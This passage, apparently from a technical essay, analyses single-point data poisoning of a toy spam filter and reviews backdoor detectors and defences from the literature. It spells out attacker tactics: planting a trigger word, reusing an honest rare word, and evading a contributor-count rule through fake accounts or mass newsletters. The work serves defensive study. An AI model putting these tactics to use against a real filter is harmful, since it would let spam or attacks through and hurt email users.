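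Real inputs vary more in length, which makes a single limit less useful. A limit high enough to accept all clean emails could also accept many that carry the Spambase patch of Peinemann and colleagues, though the same kind of limit would stop their much longer CIFAR-10 patch. A separate limit for each direction, based on how far trusted examples extend along it, would be much stricter in the directions best suited to a backdoor.

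None of these limits stops evasion. In the idealised filter, an attacker who knows the weights can cancel a typical output by adding a change of length 0.13 to the input, without poisoning the training data.

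## Whether a poison can be told from a rare honest example

Methods for finding a poison point rely on it being unusual, but an honest example can be unusual in the same way. Suppose a user of the toy spam filter receives an email saying only "gesundheit" and labels it "not spam". No other email contains that word. A spammer then gets an email into the training set that says only "florbit" and is also labeled "not spam".

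With the squared loss and C = 1, both emails have a leverage of 0.5 and a first gradient of length 1. Each ends training with a residual of −0.5 and leaves a weight of −0.5 on its word. Removing either email does not change the predictions for emails without its word.

These figures have to match because swapping the two words throughout the data would produce the same training set. Any method that uses only the numbers must therefore give both emails the same score. Only one of the words is in a dictionary, but that doesn't prove the other came from the spammer, because honest emails contain new company names and misspellings. The spammer could also have chosen "gesundheit".

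A spammer can even use the weight that the honest email leaves. If the filter counts repeated words, adding "gesundheit" twice to email 1 lowers the filter's output from 0.54 to −0.46, and the spam gets through.

Words that occur only once are common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word occurs 1/n times as often as the most common one. About half of all distinct words then occur only once. The Yahoo! collection that Weinberger and colleagues used had 40 million distinct words in 3.2 million emails. If it followed Zipf's law, the average email contained about six words that occurred nowhere else.

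### One poison among 50,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, one of them poisoned, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag about 500 honest examples. Even if it also flags the poisoned one, only about one in 500 flagged examples will be poisoned.

The number of flags doesn't show whether there is any poison, because the number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 22, so one extra flag goes unnoticed.

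The same detector looks much better when there is more poison to find. The table assumes that it catches every poison point:

| Honest examples wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Share of flags that are correct, 1 poison point | Share of flags that are correct, 500 poison points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 17% | 99% |
| 0.002% | 1 | 50% | 99.8% |

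At ten seconds each, a person could read 500 short emails in under an hour and a half. For a collection of 3.2 million emails, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 90 hours of reading. The reader would still have to guess why someone wrote "gesundheit" or "florbit".

The defender could instead discard everything the detector flags. But the flagged examples aren't a random sample, so losing them could do more harm than losing a random 1% of the data, which would hardly matter.

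### What rare examples contribute

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave a theoretical reason for keeping rare examples. It defines a learning method as memorising an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so had the example been left out of training. The toy filter memorises both one-word emails in this sense, because without them both words have a weight of zero, and the filter treats an output of zero as spam.

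Feldman argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is often a lack of data about rare cases, rather than errors in the labels. Data sets of images and text typically have a "long tail" of many small subgroups. If the training set contains only one example from a subgroup, that example may be the only useful information the model has for making predictions about other members.

Suppose that 10% of emails come from 5,000 small subgroups, each of which supplies one email in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 emails, each subgroup has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. About 1,840 honest emails would then be the only examples of their subgroups, and those subgroups would supply 3.7% of future emails. If the filter could only guess how to classify those future emails without the training examples, discarding all 1,840 would lower its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. The loss would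 be smaller if common words in the same emails were already enough to classify them.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in practice by estimating how each training example influenced each test example. They found that neural networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. They point out that losing the ability to memorise would therefore reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups.

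Useful and useless rare examples look alike during training, so a defender can have trouble telling a poison point from a rare honest example. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023), a review, describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subgroups.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another review, describes a proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising examples that are alone in their subgroup. It adds that the proof's setting may not resemble typical data sets, so it is less certain how far the theory applies.

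A trusted set of clean examples can help the defender separate some useful rare examples from the poison. A poison in an unused direction improves no prediction on clean data, so the defender could keep a rare example only if it improves the prediction on at least one trusted example. But a trusted set of 1,000 emails would contain no emails from 98% of the subgroups in the calculation above, and the defender would discard those subgroups' honest examples along with the poison. Even a trusted set of 50,000 emails would miss 37% of the subgroups.

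### Backdoors as ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that backdoors can't be told apart from natural features unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a general proof.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels as "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to predict "cat". Every altered training picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. They also found a patch that works without poisoning. Models trained on the original ImageNet tend to predict "tennis ball" for any picture with a tennis ball added. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022)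 similarly reports patches that work like backdoors in models trained on clean data.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, existing defences all make assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples have features in the network that differ from those of clean examples, others that the patch is small or that poison doesn't help accuracy on clean data. For a single point in a linear model, the corresponding assumption is that no honest example is alone in its direction. This is reasonable for a few dozen measurements taken from thousands of patients, but it fails for word counts.

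Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature raises the model's output on examples that have it. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one.

Their detector looks for a group of training examples that strongly affect the model's outputs on one another. To measure these effects, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with between 1.5% and 10% of the images poisoned. They then usually removed the 10% of images that the detector scored highest. In the first of their eight tests, the patch had cut accuracy from 87% to 20%. After they removed the images and retrained, accuracy was 85% with or without the patch.

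This definition of strength does not work with only one poison point. It requires measuring the output on one example with the feature while other examples with that feature are in the training set, and with a single poison point there are no other examples.

Even if the defender knew the patch and measured the output on patched inputs instead, "florbit" and "gesundheit" would score the same, because adding either word once changes the output by 0.5. This is also the largest imprint one poison can leave with these labels at C = 1, so making the poison look just like the honest one-word email doesn't weaken the attack.

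### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that whether an attacker can plant a backdoor depends on the memorisation capacity of the type of classifier. This capacity is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the type of classifier can label in every possible way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. A backdoor is possible if the capacity, counted over the inputs that the allowed patches can produce, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero.

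For linear classifiers with d features, if the honest data vary in only s dimensions and the attacker can add any vector, the capacity is at least d − s. The toy filter has five features, so if "florbit" and "quenzle" never occur in honest email, the honest data vary in only three dimensions and the capacity is at least two. If the honest data fill a solid convex region and every input must stay inside it, the capacity is zero.

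This spare capacity covers only inputs that honest users never produce, whereas the rare examples in Feldman's account of memorisation are part of the task. But a defender sees only a sample of honest email, and can't tell from that sample whether a word that occurs once is spare capacity or something the filter needs.

Several of Manoj and Blum's assumptions don't fit the one-point attack:

- They assume that some classifier makes no errors on honest data. The clean Phishing models in Peinemann and colleagues' first experiments misclassified about 7.5% of websites.
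- Their attacker adds many poisoned examples. For 57 features and a 95% success rate, the formula gives a number on the order of 1,200, up to an unknown constant.
- Their learner may choose any classifier that fits the training set. Such a classifier could fit one poison point without responding to the patch on other inputs, which is why the proof needs so many. Regularised training picks the shortest weights that do the job, so one point can be enough.

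Manoj and Blum also proved that filtering out backdoor examples and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems, because an algorithm for either can be converted into an algorithm for the other. Both conversions assume that the defender knows which kinds of patch the attacker might use and that these patches never change an honest input's true label.

With one poison point, the filtering half of the defense is trivial. Filtering must leave a training set on which some classifier gets nearly every example right, whichever allowed patch the attacker applies. One bad example in 50,000 raises the lowest achievable error by at most 0.002 percentage points, so a filter that removes nothing would meet this requirement. All the protection comes from training against the allowed patches, and the defender never learns which example was the poison.

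Training a spam filter against patches brings back the problem of rare words. Adding a word once changes a linear filter's output by that word's weight, whether the sender is a spammer or honest. So a filter that must ignore "gesundheit" when a spammer adds it must also ignore it in honest email.

### How researchers test recent detectors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a detector that uses 30 trusted images per class. It works in four steps:

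1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers.
2. For each image, the defender finds the weighted average of the trusted images in its class that comes closest to it, and subtracts that average.
3. Within each class, the defender looks for a group of images whose remainders are shifted in the same direction, and singles out any class where this shift is unusually large.
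4. In those classes, the defender flags images that lie far along the shared direction.

SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average across twelve attacks and three image data sets, with 0.1% to 5% of the images poisoned. It wrongly flagged 2.0% of honest images on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet. It removed nothing from data sets without poison.

The lowest poisoning rate, 0.1% of CIFAR-100, still puts 50 poisoned images in one class of 500. No other example would share a lone poison's shift, so its class would probably not stand out and the defender would keep everything in it. The researchers warn that a large remainder is not evidence of poison by itself, because a few trusted images can't cover all honest variation. When they scored images by the size of the remainder alone, detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

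*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately, which seems better suited to a single poison. It adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A backdoor patch tends to keep the prediction steady, so *RPP* flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the threshold using 100 clean images.

The method is guaranteed to detect any poisoned image that meets a certain condition. In tests on four image collections, between 84.5% and 100% of the poisoned images met it. The false-alarm rate ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, although the theorem gives a limit of about 6% for these settings. Chance variation in a set of 100 clean images would typically move the rate by only two or three percentage points. A more likely explanation for the highest rates is that the clean images didn't match the honest training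 data, which the theorem requires them to do.

Lin and colleagues also made some classes much rarer than others. On CIFAR-10, when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, their method found 87% to 97% of the poison, depending on the attack. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, their method found 52% to 100%, and most of the twelve other detectors they tried did far worse.

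These tests used groups of poisoned images and required the backdoor to succeed reliably, usually at least 90% of the time. Even an experiment showing how little poison an attack needs used 18 poisoned images. The method would also reveal little in a linear model, because the same noise changes every input's output by the same amount. The predicted probability then changes least for inputs where it is already close to 0 or 1, so the method would mostly flag clear-cut honest emails.

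*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%, and only about 5% of the papers used rates as low as 0.5%. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most did not discuss how their defence affects a model without a backdoor.

The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and a comparison without poison. On CIFAR-100, 0.5% is 250 images. Without poison, average accuracy on that dataset ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the defence. Neither these experiments nor the tests of SCR and RPP described above included an attack with only one poisoned point.

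### Requiring several contributors

A defender could avoid judging individual examples by ignoring any word that fewer than, say, three independent contributors have used. This is stricter than ignoring words that appear in only one training email, because one person can't get "florbit" past it even by sending the word a thousand times. To apply the rule to combinations of common features, the defender would have to count how many contributors' examples vary along each direction.

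The cost falls on small subgroups. The table shows how many would pass the rule in a training set of 50,000 emails, each from a different contributor:

| Contributors required | Subgroups supplying 1 email in 50,000 | Subgroups supplying 1 email in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |

Khaddaj and colleagues make the same objection to partition voting, which also relies on features that many examples share. They consider it unrealistic to expect good accuracy from such features alone. In a spam filter, the loss of accuracy may be small because most emails also contain common words. The defender can reduce it further by applying the rule only to words that count towards "not spam", the ones spammers want. But an attacker could still plant a word that gets a competitor's legitimate mail blocked.

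The rule also fails to stop some attacks that use a single poison point. Suppose it requires two contributors and one honest user has already sent the "gesundheit" email. The filter ignores the word until a spammer sends a second email containing only "gesundheit", labeled "not spam". Two contributors have now used the word, so its weight goes from zero to −0.67. The poison point leaves a larger imprint than it would have left in an unused direction.

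The spammer has to guess a word that is exactly one contributor short of the requirement. Under Zipf's law, about half of all distinct words occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twentieth occur four times, so raising the requirement makes guessing harder but not hopeless.

An attacker can also pose as several people. If the rule requires three contributors, the attacker can send one email containing only "florbit" from each of three fake accounts, which gives the word a weight of −0.75. The poison then appears to have more support than an honest word that only two people have used.

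A spammer may not need fake accounts when recipients supply the labels. The spammer could send a harmless newsletter containing "florbit" to thousands of real users, some of whom would mark it "not spam". Those users are independent of one another, but the word came from a single sender, so the defender has to count separate senders as well as separate labellers. A research group that collects data from 20 known hospitals can check that its contributors are separate. An email provider would find this much harder, because a new address costs almost nothing.
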